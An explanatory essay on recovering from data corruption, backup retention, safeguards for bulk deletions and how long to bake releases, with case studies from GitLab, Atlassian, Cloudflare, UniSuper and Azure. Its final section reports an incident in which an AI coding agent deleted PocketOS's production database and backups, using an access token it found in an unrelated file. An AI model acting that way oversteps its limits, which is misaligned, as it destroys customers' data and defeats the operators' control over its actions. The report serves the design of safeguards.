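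A large loss of Gmail data in February 2011 was much easier to notice, and an alarm alerted the engineers. They restored more than 99% of the data from tape within the time they had estimated. In both years Google had recently rehearsed this kind of recovery. Replicas cannot replace tape backups, because they copy a mistaken deletion like any other change.

### How long to keep backups

Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. A bug begins damaging records on day 0, and somebody notices on day 45. The oldest backup is then from day 15, so no clean copy remains. If the company keeps backups for 60 days, it still has clean copies and about 15 days to save one before the last expires.

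Backups therefore have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover the corruption and then find its cause. Thirty days would have been too short for a fault like Google Music's. If nightly backups had been kept for 30 days, the 5 February backup, the last from before the program's first run, would have expired on 6 March, the day the user complained.

Google says that people report or detect most data problems and account hijackings within 60 days, and sees little reason to keep deleted data recoverable for longer. The 60-day figure is a weaker guide for backups, since the hardest cases can take months to discover. A company can store old backups cheaply by keeping fewer of them. Thirty nightly backups plus weekly ones going back six months come to about 52 copies. If the company finds damage 45 days after it occurred, the newest clean copy predates the damage by at most about a week.

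Keeping backups longer has two drawbacks. A company that has promised to erase users' data cannot keep it in backups indefinitely. The current program may also be unable to read an old backup's schema, so the team has to keep the code that converts it.

### Repairing without losing newer data

Replacing the live database with a clean 45-day-old copy would also discard every legitimate change made since then. A shop with 10,000 orders a day would lose about 450,000 orders.

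Many databases keep an ordered log of every write. Engineers can restore an old backup and replay the log up to a chosen moment, which is called point-in-time recovery. This works well when somebody notices a bad command within ten minutes, but badly when a bug has been running for 45 days. If the engineers stop the replay at the point where the bug started, they lose the good writes that followed, and if they continue, they repeat the bad ones.

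Logs of the original requests also help, because the company can process them again with the corrected program. While doing so, it must turn off effects outside the database, such as charges, or customers could pay twice.

Replay is easiest when the damaged data was derived from a source that is still intact. On 1 April 2026, a failed upgrade disrupted GitHub's code search. GitHub reset the search index to an earlier point and rebuilt the rest from the repositories (GitHub, 2026). Search was back by 17:00 UTC, with outdated results, and was current by 23:45.

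In other cases the team can repair the damaged records without restoring the whole database. It loads the clean backup into a separate database and compares it with the live one. Suppose a bug has been cutting off long street addresses whenever customers edit their profiles. The team can copy the address from the backup for any customer who still lives at the same place. If a customer has moved since the backup, the correct address may survive only in a request log. Customers who joined after the bug began are not in the backup. The team may have to ask some customers for their addresses.

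Repairing the data takes longer than fixing the program. On 20 April 2026, a fault kept new issues (entries where users report bugs or plan work) from appearing on GitHub's project boards. GitHub ended the fault by 15:04 UTC, but repairing the boards took another 14 hours.

### Finding damage sooner

Constraints, which are rules the database enforces on every write, are usually the easiest protection to add. For example, a constraint can require that a price is not negative or that an order belongs to an existing customer. Constraints can turn silent damage into an error, which a canary can detect. They don't catch wrong values that the rules allow, such as €2,000 for a €20 order.

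Invariant checks regularly test stored data for conditions that should always hold, such as every song's record pointing to an audio file. Google runs most of Gmail's checks daily, and they use a significant part of Gmail's computing power. Its largest check takes 10 to 14 days to cover all the data. A daily check for missing audio could have exposed the Google Music fault about four weeks before the user did. Google advises checking only conditions whose violation would be disastrous, because engineers abandon checks that fail after every harmless change.

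These checks miss damage that leaves the data consistent. If a bug removes a song and every record of it, the checks have no inconsistency to find. Google suggests an alarm that goes off when the total deletion rate far exceeds normal, for example at ten times its 95th percentile. This would catch a sudden mass deletion, whether a bug or a person caused it. But a bug that deletes ten rows a minute removes 432,000 in 30 days and might never set off the alarm on a large service.

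A team can also run the same requests through the old and new code and compare the results. Heaton (2015), in *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe*, describes checking new code "in the dark" beside the old code during a large migration. Keleher, in *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, recommends the same for a backfill, starting with a small part of the data so that mistakes appear quickly. Running both versions roughly doubles the computing work, and engineers have to explain every difference. The comparison would probably have exposed GitHub's merge fault, because the old and new code would have produced different files from the same group. It misses mistakes that both versions make, and it ends when the team retires the old code.

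Reconciliation with outside records generally takes the most work, because the other records have their own format and timetable. A shop can compare its payments with the bank's statement, or its stock list with the goods on the shelves. This can find errors that pass every internal check, but it doesn't work for data that nobody else records, such as a user's playlists. It can also be slow. If the bank sends a statement once a month, an error from the first day it covers is about 30 days old when the statement arrives. By the time somebody has explained the difference, a shop that keeps backups for 30 days no longer has a clean copy.

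## Bulk deletions and other changes that cannot be undone

A bulk deletion can destroy as much in minutes as a slow bug would damage in months. Someone usually notices soon, but the command may already have finished, so the permanent loss depends on how much the team can restore.

### How far a change can be undone

Changes differ in how much of the earlier state anyone can bring back.

| Degree | Example | What stays lost |
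|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Turning a feature flag off again | Only the time it was on |
| Restoration with loss | Going back to last night's backup | Everything written since the backup |
| Compensation only | Refunding a wrong charge | The customer's time, and any payment that failed because the money was gone |
| No return | Destroying the only copy of a recording, or publishing a secret | The recording, or the secrecy |

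Compensation means making up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. After a leak, a team can replace a published password, which helps if nobody has used it yet, but it cannot replace a patient's published medical history. A canary does not protect against leaks, because showing a secret file to 1% of visitors publishes it. Delaying an action does help. For example, a mail program can hold each message for a minute so that the sender can cancel it.

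Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave irreversible decisions a popular name, one-way doors, in a 2016 letter to shareholders, which Retail Week reprints. He wants people to make them slowly, after wide consultation. He would leave reversible decisions, or two-way doors, to individuals or small groups. His main worry was that large companies use the slow process for everything. In its letter for 2024, Amazon says the vast majority of decisions are two-way doors.

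The distinction between one-way and two-way doors is harder to apply to computer commands, because the same command can be reversible one day and irreversible the next. A team can undo the deletion of a database while it has a recent, working backup, but not once the backups have stopped, and the command looks the same in both cases. If nobody has ever restored a backup, the team is only assuming that it can undo the deletion.

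### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own address prefixes, which Cloudflare announces through BGP. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains how an automated clean-up withdrew about a quarter of these prefixes.

1. Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes from the service. Staff did this by hand, and the company wanted to replace that risky manual work as part of Code Orange, its safety programme. A new task would regularly ask the address database which prefixes were awaiting deletion, then delete them.

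2. The task's request included the name of the filter, `pending_delete`, but gave it no value. The server applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it returned every customer prefix. The task treated the whole reply as a list of prefixes to delete.

3. The task started at 17:56 UTC, ten minutes after its release. It worked through the list, deleting prefixes and their service bindings, the settings that connect a prefix to Cloudflare's products. Any change to the address database reached the whole network immediately.

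4. At 18:13 Cloudflare began investigating failures on one of its own websites. An engineer found the task and stopped it at 18:46, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes were gone.

5. At 19:19 Cloudflare told customers that they could announce their prefixes again from the dashboard. It restored about 800 prefixes an hour or so later. The other 300 had lost their service bindings, so the dashboard could not help, and engineers had to send new settings to every machine on the network. They finished at 23:03.

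Tuber and Trumic report an outage of 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline adds up to an hour less, with 50 minutes of deletion followed by 4 hours 17 minutes of repair.

The task removed about 22 prefixes a minute, so the whole list would have taken more than three hours. The slow pace limited the damage, but this was not a staged rollout, because nothing checked the results between deletions. Cloudflare was also fortunate that one of its own websites failed early.

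Before the release, engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix. They had not tested the task acting by itself, and their test data was not realistic enough to expose the fault.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the outage. Cloudflare's mistake was to automate the deletions before limiting them. Someone removing prefixes by hand can also choose the wrong one, but is unlikely to choose 1,100. Cloudflare was still building staged changes and better checks for the address database when it released the task. It has since planned to add a circuit breaker, which stops changes that are happening too fast or too broadly, and to keep copies of the settings so that it can quickly return a customer to a working version.

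### Four earlier deletions

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how an engineer removed many more servers than intended by mistyping one input to a command. The engineer was investigating slow billing in S3, Amazon's file storage service, and following an established procedure to take a few servers out of use. The servers removed included some that S3 needed to find and store files. AWS then had to restart two subsystems completely. It had not done this in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. For two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page, because the page's controls depended on S3.

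GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost data on 31 January 2017 when an engineer ran a deletion on its main database instead of the standby copy. The standby had fallen too far behind to catch up, so engineers needed to empty it and copy everything again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer noticed the mistake within a second or two and stopped the deletion, but about 300 GB was already gone.

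GitLab had several ways to recover, and most of them failed. The standby was already empty. The daily backups did not exist because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time. The receiving server rejected the emails reporting these errors because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough, but nobody was responsible for testing them.

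The best remaining copy was one an engineer had made for a test about six hours earlier. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The copy was on slow disks, and moving it took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the changes made after that copy, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, accidentally deleted customers' sites while trying to remove an old app from them (Atlassian, 2022). The team requesting the deletion supplied the sites' identification numbers instead of the app's. The deletion service accepted either kind and had no prompt to confirm which one the user meant. On 5 April 2022, it deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

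Atlassian had first run the script successfully on 30 sites. But the ID numbers for those sites came from before the misunderstanding and correctly referred to the app, so the trial did not test the new list. Reviewers had concentrated on how the script called the deletion service, and the test environment did not contain the ID numbers. Monitoring raised no alarm because the sites were deleted through a standard process. A customer complained after eight minutes, while the script was still running.

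Atlassian had good backups and could restore one site, or move all its customers to a new environment, but it had no quick way to restore hundreds of deleted sites alongside those still in use. Its first method created a new site for each deleted one and needed about 70 steps, partly because other records still referred to the old site's identifiers. At that pace, the work would have taken three weeks. A second method reused the old identifiers and needed just over 30 steps. The last customers got their sites back after 14 days. The script had also deleted contact details, so Atlassian could not easily reach many of the people affected, and they could not use its normal support form.

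The deletion at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, resulted from a field left blank a year earlier. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff left the field empty in an internal tool when they set up UniSuper's private cloud, a group of servers reserved for the fund, in early 2023. The tool then gave the private cloud a one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. Google normally warns customers before deletions they have requested, but nobody had requested this one, so UniSuper got no warning.

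UniSuper (2024) reported the outage on 2 May 2024. Members could log in again on 9 May, and the last online services returned on 15 May. At first UniSuper and Google said the deletion had removed copies in two geographies. Google later described one private cloud across two zones of a single region. Either way, the second copy didn't help, because it was part of what Google's system deleted. Separate backups in the same region survived, and UniSuper had others with another provider. Money magazine's *UniSuper members regain access to accounts* quotes the fund as saying it had "absolutely minimal data loss".

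| Incident | Intended deletion | Actual deletion | Length of outage | Permanent loss | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, January 2017 | Files on the standby database | About 300 GB on the main database | About 18 hours | About six hours of changes | A tested backup |
| S3, February 2017 | A few servers | Enough to stop two subsystems | 4 hours 17 minutes | None reported | A minimum number of servers |
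| Atlassian, April 2022 | An old app | 883 whole sites | Up to 14 days | Up to five minutes of data | A check of what each number referred to; soft delete |
| UniSuper, May 2024 | None | A private cloud | 13 days | Minimal, according to UniSuper | A warning before automatic deletion |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Prefixes awaiting deletion | About 1,100 customer prefixes | About 5 hours | None reported | Refusal of an empty filter; a cap |

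### Deleting in bulk

These cases suggest a procedure in which the irreversible step comes last.

1. Preview the exact list and count. The program should print what it would delete, with the name and type of each item, and somebody should compare the total with a figure written down beforehand. At Cloudflare the count alone would have exposed the fault. At Atlassian the count would have looked right, since there were as many sites as apps to remove, but a list headed "883 sites" might have stopped the script. The deletion should then use the approved list, because running the search again could return something different.

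2. Refuse empty filters. A request that means "everything" should have to include that word. The same rule would have helped UniSuper: an empty field for the length of a term should cause an error or leave the servers running. Google also searched its records afterwards for other private clouds with the same hidden end date, which is worth doing for any automatic deletion.

3. Cap the rate and the total. Atlassian needed 75 minutes from the start of the script to connect it with the complaints. At ten sites an hour, it would have deleted about 12 by then, though fewer deletions might also have meant a later complaint. The whole job would have taken under four days, which is acceptable for removing an old app. The cap should apply to everything deleted in a day, or somebody can get round it by running several small jobs. For servers the team also needs a floor, such as the one AWS added, which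 blocks a removal that would leave a subsystem with too little capacity.

4. Soft delete for a stated period. The program marks the items as deleted and hides them, but keeps them recoverable for, say, 30 days. Hiding them matters, because people complain about data they can't find. An outage still begins at once, but engineers can end it by removing the marks instead of rebuilding every record.

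5. Keep backups under separate credentials. An account or program that can delete the live data should have no power to delete the backups. They should also be outside whatever somebody might cancel as a unit, such as a subscription or a private cloud.

6. Test a restore at the size of the likely mistake. Restoring one site did not prepare Atlassian for restoring 883. The team should time the test as well. GitLab's disks could copy around 60 megabits a second, so even 300 GB would have taken 11 hours.

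7. Purge, which means deleting the marked items permanently. The team repeats the preview first, because somebody may have started using an item again.

Soft delete does not protect data from a script that can skip that step. TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's explanation that its script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, and that staff ran it in the wrong mode. Permanent deletion is safer in a separate program that accepts only items that have been marked for the full retention period. In a later update, Atlassian said it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites and was adding a delay.

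GitLab chose not to rely on blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer delete command would not protect against a damaged disk or the many other ways to lose data. It concentrated on recovery and on making it more obvious which machine an engineer was using. Those priorities were sensible for a company without working backups. But previewing a deletion takes almost no effort, and Atlassian took two weeks to recover even though its backups were good.

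### What thirty days of storage are worth

Suppose a company wants to delete 20 terabytes of old customer files. Storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, so keeping the files costs $400 a month, or $24,000 over five years. One such deletion in 500 includes files that customers still need, and permanently losing those files would cost the company $2 million more than restoring them. If the company permanently deletes the files immediately, its expected loss is $4,000 (2,000,000 ÷ 500).

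Now suppose the company hides the files before purging them. Complaints reveal 80% of mistakes within 30 days, 90% within 60 and 93% within 90.

| Purge after | Storage saved over five years | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | $24,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 30 days | $23,600 | $800 | $22,800 |
| 60 days | $23,200 | $400 | $22,800 |
| 90 days | $22,800 | $280 | $22,520 |
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 |

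A manager who compares only purging today with keeping the files would purge today and gain $20,000. Waiting 30 days would gain $2,800 more. Economists argue that when a choice is irreversible and useful information is still coming, waiting has a value that a yes-or-no comparison leaves out. By the third month, little new information is arriving, and the extra storage costs more than it saves.

The chance of a mistake is the least certain number in this calculation. A company can improve its estimate by recording how often it has had to reverse a deletion. It can also calculate the break-even point. Storing the files for thirty days before purging them saves money on average if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 4,000, and few teams could claim that theirs is lower. If the company also has a tested backup of the files, a wrong purge costs less, so waiting is worth less.

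Waiting helps only if somebody might notice the mistake in that time. If the files are tax records that nobody opens until the end of the year, hiding them for 30 days in June won't reveal a mistake. The company should instead ask the records' owners, or wait until the owners next need the files.

### Data that the law says to erase

If a company has a legal duty to delete data, keeping it soft-deleted for a month may breach that duty. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right in certain cases to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The company must normally also tell them within a month what it has done, but that deadline for replying does not permit it to keep the data for a month. Thieves can also steal soft-deleted data, because the company has only hidden it.

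This is a good reason to shorten the soft-delete period for erasure requests, but not to abandon soft delete for everything else. None of the five mistakes above happened while a company was erasing personal data to meet a legal duty. Removing an old app or emptying a standby database could have waited. When a person requests erasure, the company can first check their identity and account, then hide the data from nearly all staff and purge it after a few days. Each request covers one person, so a daily cap on erasures rarely delays requests. If hundreds of accounts suddenly appear on the erasure list, somebody should review it before the purge.

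Removing one person's data from an old backup can be impractical. The company can instead let the backup expire on schedule and keep a list of the account numbers it has erased. If it restores the backup, it repeats those erasures before anyone uses the data.

Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and erase the data by destroying the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. But destroying the wrong keys would make the backups unreadable along with the live data. Key deletions therefore need their own short soft-delete period and a lower cap than any other kind of deletion.

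## Choosing how long to wait before widening a release

Hiding deleted files for 30 days before purging them works because most complaints arrive within that time. A team widening a release must also decide how long to watch each stage before moving to the next, though on a shorter scale. The right wait depends on the fault, because some faults appear only after many requests and others only after many days.

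### Faults that need traffic and faults that need time

Suppose each request has the same small chance r of triggering a fault. The chance that n requests all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A team that has seen no failures in n requests can therefore take 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the fault rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a fault that occurs once in a million requests at that confidence level, a canary has to handle three million without a failure. That takes 8 hours 20 minutes at 100 requests a second and almost a week at five, so a larger canary shortens the wait.

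The rule works only if the fault leaves a recognisable trace, such as a crash or a new error message. If the fault produces an ordinary timeout, and one request in 1,000 times out anyway, three million requests will produce about 3,000 timeouts. That number varies by about 55 by chance, so three more make no visible difference. Even a team that knew the normal rate exactly would need about four billion requests before the extra timeouts reached twice the chance variation. The requests also have to be varied, because a million near-identical requests from one customer's script test very little.

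A larger canary doesn't help catch faults that take time to appear. If a new version leaks memory, failing to free what it no longer needs, and each process runs out on day nine, no server crashes before then, whether the canary has five servers or 500. Frequent releases can hide such a leak because each release restarts the processes. The leak may first cause an outage when the team stops releasing over a holiday.

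A three-day wait still gives some protection against this leak. The canary crashes on day nine, while servers that received the version three days later would not crash until day twelve. The team can use those three days only if someone is still watching the canary after the rollout finishes.

### What a quiet period proves

Let p be the chance that a change is bad before anyone has watched it, and F(T) the share of bad changes that would have shown themselves by time T. If nothing has gone wrong by then, and good changes do not raise alarms, the chance that the change is bad is:

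p(1 − F(T)) ÷ (1 − pF(T))

For example, suppose that 2% of 10,000 changes are bad and that 70% of bad changes cause visible problems within a day. Of the 200 bad changes, 140 are exposed and 60 stay hidden. That leaves 9,860 changes with no visible problems, of which 60, or 0.61%, are bad. A day without visible problems therefore reduces the chance that a change is bad to less than a third of the original 2%.

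Suppose the canary can never reveal a fifth of bad changes, perhaps because they harm the control equally or need data that does not exist yet. Even if the team waits long enough to catch the other 160 of the 200, 40 bad changes remain among the 9,840 that show no problem, so the risk that such a change is bad never falls below about 0.41%.

Waiting longer is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the delay. The chance that a fault shows between T and a later time U, given that none has shown by T, is p(F(U) − F(T)) ÷ (1 − pF(T)). To get the expected saving, the team multiplies this chance by the loss it would avoid by catching the fault in the canary rather than after widening the release. In the table, that loss is $1 million and each day of delay costs $300. The values of F are invented and never exceed 80%.

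| Wait | Bad changes that have shown | Chance that a quiet change is bad | Expected saving from this stretch | Cost of this stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.00% | – | – |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.01% | $10,000 | $13 |
| 1 day | 70% | 0.61% | $4,040 | $288 |
| 3 days | 75% | 0.51% | $1,014 | $600 |
| 7 days | 78% | 0.45% | $609 | $1,200 |
| 14 days | 79% | 0.43% | $203 | $2,100 |

This team should widen the release after about three days. By then, four fifths of the remaining risk comes from faults the canary can never reveal, so the money a longer wait would cost is better spent on other protection, such as tests with malformed data or a quicker rollback.

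A long wait can also make the next release riskier. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, so new changes queue up behind it. If a team finishes one change a day and each has a 2% chance of being bad, a week's wait produces a release of seven changes with a 13% chance that at least one is bad. If that release fails, engineers have seven changes to consider as possible causes.

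### How soon faults appear

Few companies publish data on how long faults take to appear. Some of the most detailed evidence is about Microsoft's Azure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors Azure's releases and stops those that seem to be causing faults.

Gandalf runs a fast and a slow analysis of each release. The fast analysis covers the hour before and the hour after deployment on each machine, and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slow analysis covers 30 days and takes about three hours. According to Li and colleagues, most catastrophic faults at Azure appear within an hour of the rollout, which suggests that F rises steeply at first.

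The longer Gandalf monitors a release, the harder it becomes to decide whether that release caused a fault, because other changes keep arriving. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several in one day. Gandalf therefore counts each fault as a vote against the components deployed on that machine before the fault occurred. It totals the votes over one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since the deployment, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so recent deployments are considered more likely causes. Similar faults in the 72 hours before a deployment count as evidence that it was not the cause. Gandalf also rules out a component if too many machines that never received it show the same fault.

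In one case, an update to Azure's network software reached a canary region, and machines began crashing 24 to 72 hours later. A 12-hour wait would have ended before the first crash. The update's script had missed one version of the network hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update, although many other updates were rolling out in the same clusters.

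Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to software on the machines that host customers' virtual machines. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and Li and colleagues report that no bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of suspicious releases before production.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Its recall, the share of real faults it caught, was therefore 37 out of 39, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, but that looks like the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which is much easier to keep high.

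These are good results, though they come from the people who built the system and count only faults that somebody traced to a release. The paper describes a case in which a faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate harm. When a customer's operating system update later tried to access the missing folder and triggered faults, Gandalf wrongly attributed them to the customer's update.

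### Estimating F from past incidents

A team can estimate F from its own records by noting how long each bad change took to have an observable effect. F for one day is then the share of bad changes that took a day or less.

Such records usually undercount late faults. Engineers may attribute a fault to a more recent change, as Gandalf did with the missing folder. The next release may replace a leaking version before it crashes, and some slow damage goes unnoticed. Changes from last month also haven't had time to show a fault that takes three months, so an estimate for 90 days should use only changes that are at least 90 days old. Automatic verdicts like Gandalf's add a further bias because they already give more weight to recent deployments, and a value of F calculated from them would partly reflect that weighting.

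Unrecorded late faults can make a company greatly underestimate the risk of a change that has caused no trouble so far. Suppose a company made 2,000 changes, knows that 40 were bad, and saw 28 of those fail within a day. According to its records, a change that has been quiet for a day has a 0.61% chance of being bad (12 of 1,972). If another ten changes had late faults that were never recorded, the true figure is 1.12% (22 of 1,972). That is nearly double the estimate, because all ten were among the changes that looked safe after a day.

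Even with complete records, 40 incidents are a small sample. If 28 of them showed up within a day, the true share could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%. With p at 2%, the remaining risk after a quiet day would then be between 0.4% and 0.9%.

The estimate of p should come from changes of the same kind, since Rogers showed that earlier phases of a project may be a poor guide to the next. In the table's example, the team should wait a day if p is 1% and a week if it is 5%. Doubling the cost of an outage has nearly the same effect as doubling p, so it makes sense to redo the calculation with low and high values of each uncertain number. If three days comes out best every time, the team doesn't need a better estimate.

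### Daily, weekly and monthly cycles

F does not rise smoothly, because many fault triggers follow the calendar. A canary that starts on Friday evening and runs for 48 hours ends before Monday morning's traffic. For most business software, a full working day is more useful for finding faults than a whole weekend.

Google also warns against judging a release by comparing the system before and after it. For a Monday release, this may mean comparing a working day with a weekend. Running the canary and the control at the same time avoids this mistake, but a canary that ends before a busy day is still not tested under that day's traffic.

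Some faults depend on the hour of the deployment. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes one on 29 September 2026, when a planned deployment in Sweden cleared a service's caches during peak hours. Two existing bugs made the effect worse, and within about 20 minutes another service was getting 20 times its normal traffic. Customers of Azure's AI services had failed and slow requests for almost six hours. At night, the caches might well have refilled unnoticed, so at least one small early stage should start at a busy time.

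Monthly events, such as payroll or invoicing, are harder to cover because waiting a month before widening every release would be impractical. A team can instead schedule a change to the invoicing code so that the canary is running at the end of the month, or test the change beforehand on a copy of last month's data.

### Published bake times

Amazon combines a minimum time with a minimum amount of traffic. According to Graphite, Amazon's typical minimum wait is 12 hours for the first regional wave but only two to four hours for later waves. A team may also require, for example, at least 100 requests to a particular function before the rollout continues. By the rule of three, 100 requests without a failure only rule out fault rates above about 3%, which is enough to catch a function that is broken for everyone but not a rare fault. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) credits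 the original article to Clare Liguori, and Amazon may have changed these times since then.

Shorter waits for later waves are reasonable because the first group of servers keeps running the release while the others receive it. By the last wave, the team may have watched that first group for a day or more. This works only if the checks still include the early groups.

Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* recommends measuring bake times in hours and days, so that people in different regions or with different tasks have time to use the new version normally. *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* commits Microsoft to waiting at least 24 hours between phases of a production rollout of API Management.

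Waits can differ widely within a single service. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) give three speeds for Microsoft's website delivery service. New software took two to three weeks to reach every location. Security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, went out daily, with a bake time of more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings went everywhere in five to ten minutes, because customers of such services expect that speed.

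### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Those few minutes included several stages, each with a health check, and the settings behind the October 2025 outage passed every check. On each server, a controlling process loaded the new settings, and the processes that handled customers' traffic began using them. The server then reported success, which allowed the rollout to continue. A background task freed the memory that held old settings later, when the new settings were already in use around the world. A bug in that clean-up crashed the controlling process, which took down the rest of the server's traffic software.

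A longer bake time could have caught this fault if the clean-up had run during it. Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits, which raised the time for a worldwide change to about 45 minutes. It also made servers finish all processing of new settings before reporting success. Tiwari and colleagues say that a fault caused by incompatible settings should now be detectable within ten seconds at every stage.

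The longer waits increase T in the formula, and the change to the servers increases F for the same T. Raising F is the better remedy where possible, because customers don't have to wait for it. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut the time for a worldwide change to about 20 minutes once all the new safeguards were in place, including the separate process that tries each configuration first. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent faulty settings. The trial process crashed as intended, and the update stopped within about five seconds without affecting customers' traffic.

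The drill tested a fault that appears as soon as a server processes the settings. It provides little evidence about settings that fail only under heavy traffic or after a week.

### Skipping the wait for urgent security updates

When attackers are already using a security hole, every unpatched server is at risk during the wait, so some companies allow an exception. AWS normally releases its ready-made firewall rules in three stages, starting with a release candidate for testing. For critical security risks, it may skip those stages and send an update quickly across its regions, giving customers as much notice as possible.

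In the table's example, waiting from the end of the first hour to the end of the first day saves about $4,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $2 million, making an exception and skipping those 23 hours is worthwhile once the chance of such an attack during them exceeds about 0.2%. The chance could easily be higher for a security hole that attackers are known to be using.

Skipping the first hour is much harder to justify. Waiting that hour saves $10,000, so the chance of an attack within it would have to exceed 0.5%, which is more than 50 times the hourly risk that justifies skipping the rest of the day. A hurried repair is also more likely to be faulty, and if p is 10% instead of 2%, waiting the first hour saves $50,000.

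CrowdStrike's rule in July 2024 and Cloudflare's change in December 2025 were both meant to protect customers from attacks, and a short trial on a few machines would probably have exposed either fault. Exceptions for urgent changes also tend to become the usual route, because most teams can think of a reason why their own change is urgent.

Postponing updates also has dangers. Azure had paused operating system updates for a group of network gateways. Microsoft reports that when the pause expired on 30 September 2026, many of the updates resumed at once, and the restarting gateways overwhelmed a service that supplied their configuration. Some gateways work in redundant pairs. The system marked the first of a pair as healthy before it had its configuration back, then updated the second, so some customers lost their connection altogether. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages.

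The best compromise is usually to shorten the wait and watch more closely. In early 2018, Azure had to patch millions of machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. Microsoft set Gandalf, its rollout-monitoring system, to miss as few problems as possible, and accepted more false alarms because it had enough engineers to investigate them all. Teams also followed the rollout on Gandalf's monitoring pages.

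A team can write down such an exception in advance. The exception might reduce a one-day bake time to 15 minutes but keep the canary, the health checks and the ability to stop the release, and require someone outside the team to agree that the update is urgent. If turning off the vulnerable feature would block the attack, the team can do that first and release the full repair at a normal pace. Skipping the canary entirely makes sense only when an attack is under way and the team has no quicker way to block it. Even then, the team should first test the repair on one machine if it cannot be rolled back.

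### Getting the same evidence sooner

Traffic replay shortens the wait for faults that appear only after many requests. The team records real requests and sends them to the new version faster than they originally arrived. At 1,000 a second, three million requests take 50 minutes instead of more than eight hours. The team can also use a recording of the last month-end to test month-end invoicing in the middle of the month.

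A related method, which Google calls teeing, copies live requests to the new version and discards its answers. Copied traffic can distort the test. For example, if the two versions share a cache, the new one may look fast because the old one has just fetched the same data. The team also has to turn off outside effects such as charging customers, as it does when replaying logs after data corruption. Neither method tests a new feature for which no requests exist yet. According to Google, artificial requests can run most of a program's code but are poor at recreating the states of a live system.

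Accelerated ageing helps reveal faults that normally take days to appear. A process that leaks 10 megabytes an hour and has 2,160 megabytes to spare runs out of memory after nine days. A test copy with only 240 megabytes to spare fails within a day. Comparing the trend in memory use with the control's is often simpler. After 12 hours, the new version has gained 120 megabytes and the old version nothing, so the team can calculate when the new one will crash. If the leak grows with the number of requests rather than with time, replaying traffic ten times as fast makes the process fail in about a tenth of the time.

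A process under artificial strain may also fail in ways it never otherwise would, so engineers have to check whether each failure could occur in normal use. Extra traffic or less memory does not make date-dependent faults appear sooner, so those faults need tests with the clock set forward.

A long-lived control group lets a team widen a release while still comparing it with the old version. For example, the team might keep 1% of servers on the old version for a month after upgrading the rest. If memory use or customer complaints then rise only on the new version, the release is probably responsible. This gives no warning before the rollout, but it makes late faults easier to find and trace to their cause. It also improves the records the team uses to estimate F.

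As with a short canary, the team should start the control servers afresh when the release begins. The team also has to keep applying security fixes to the old version, and can't drop any database column that version still reads. A team that releases weekly and compares each release for a month would have to keep about four old versions running, so most teams would do better to reserve month-long comparisons for changes whose harm is likely to appear late.

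## Rating an AI agent's actions by reach and reversibility

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands or calling online services. It can delete a company's database in seconds, which leaves no time to try the action on a small part of the system and watch the result. A team can instead require each action to pass a check, called a gate, before it runs. Several proposals from 2026 rate actions by how far they reach and how reversible they are.

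### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for tests, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

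A single call removed the production volume and the backups stored in it within nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

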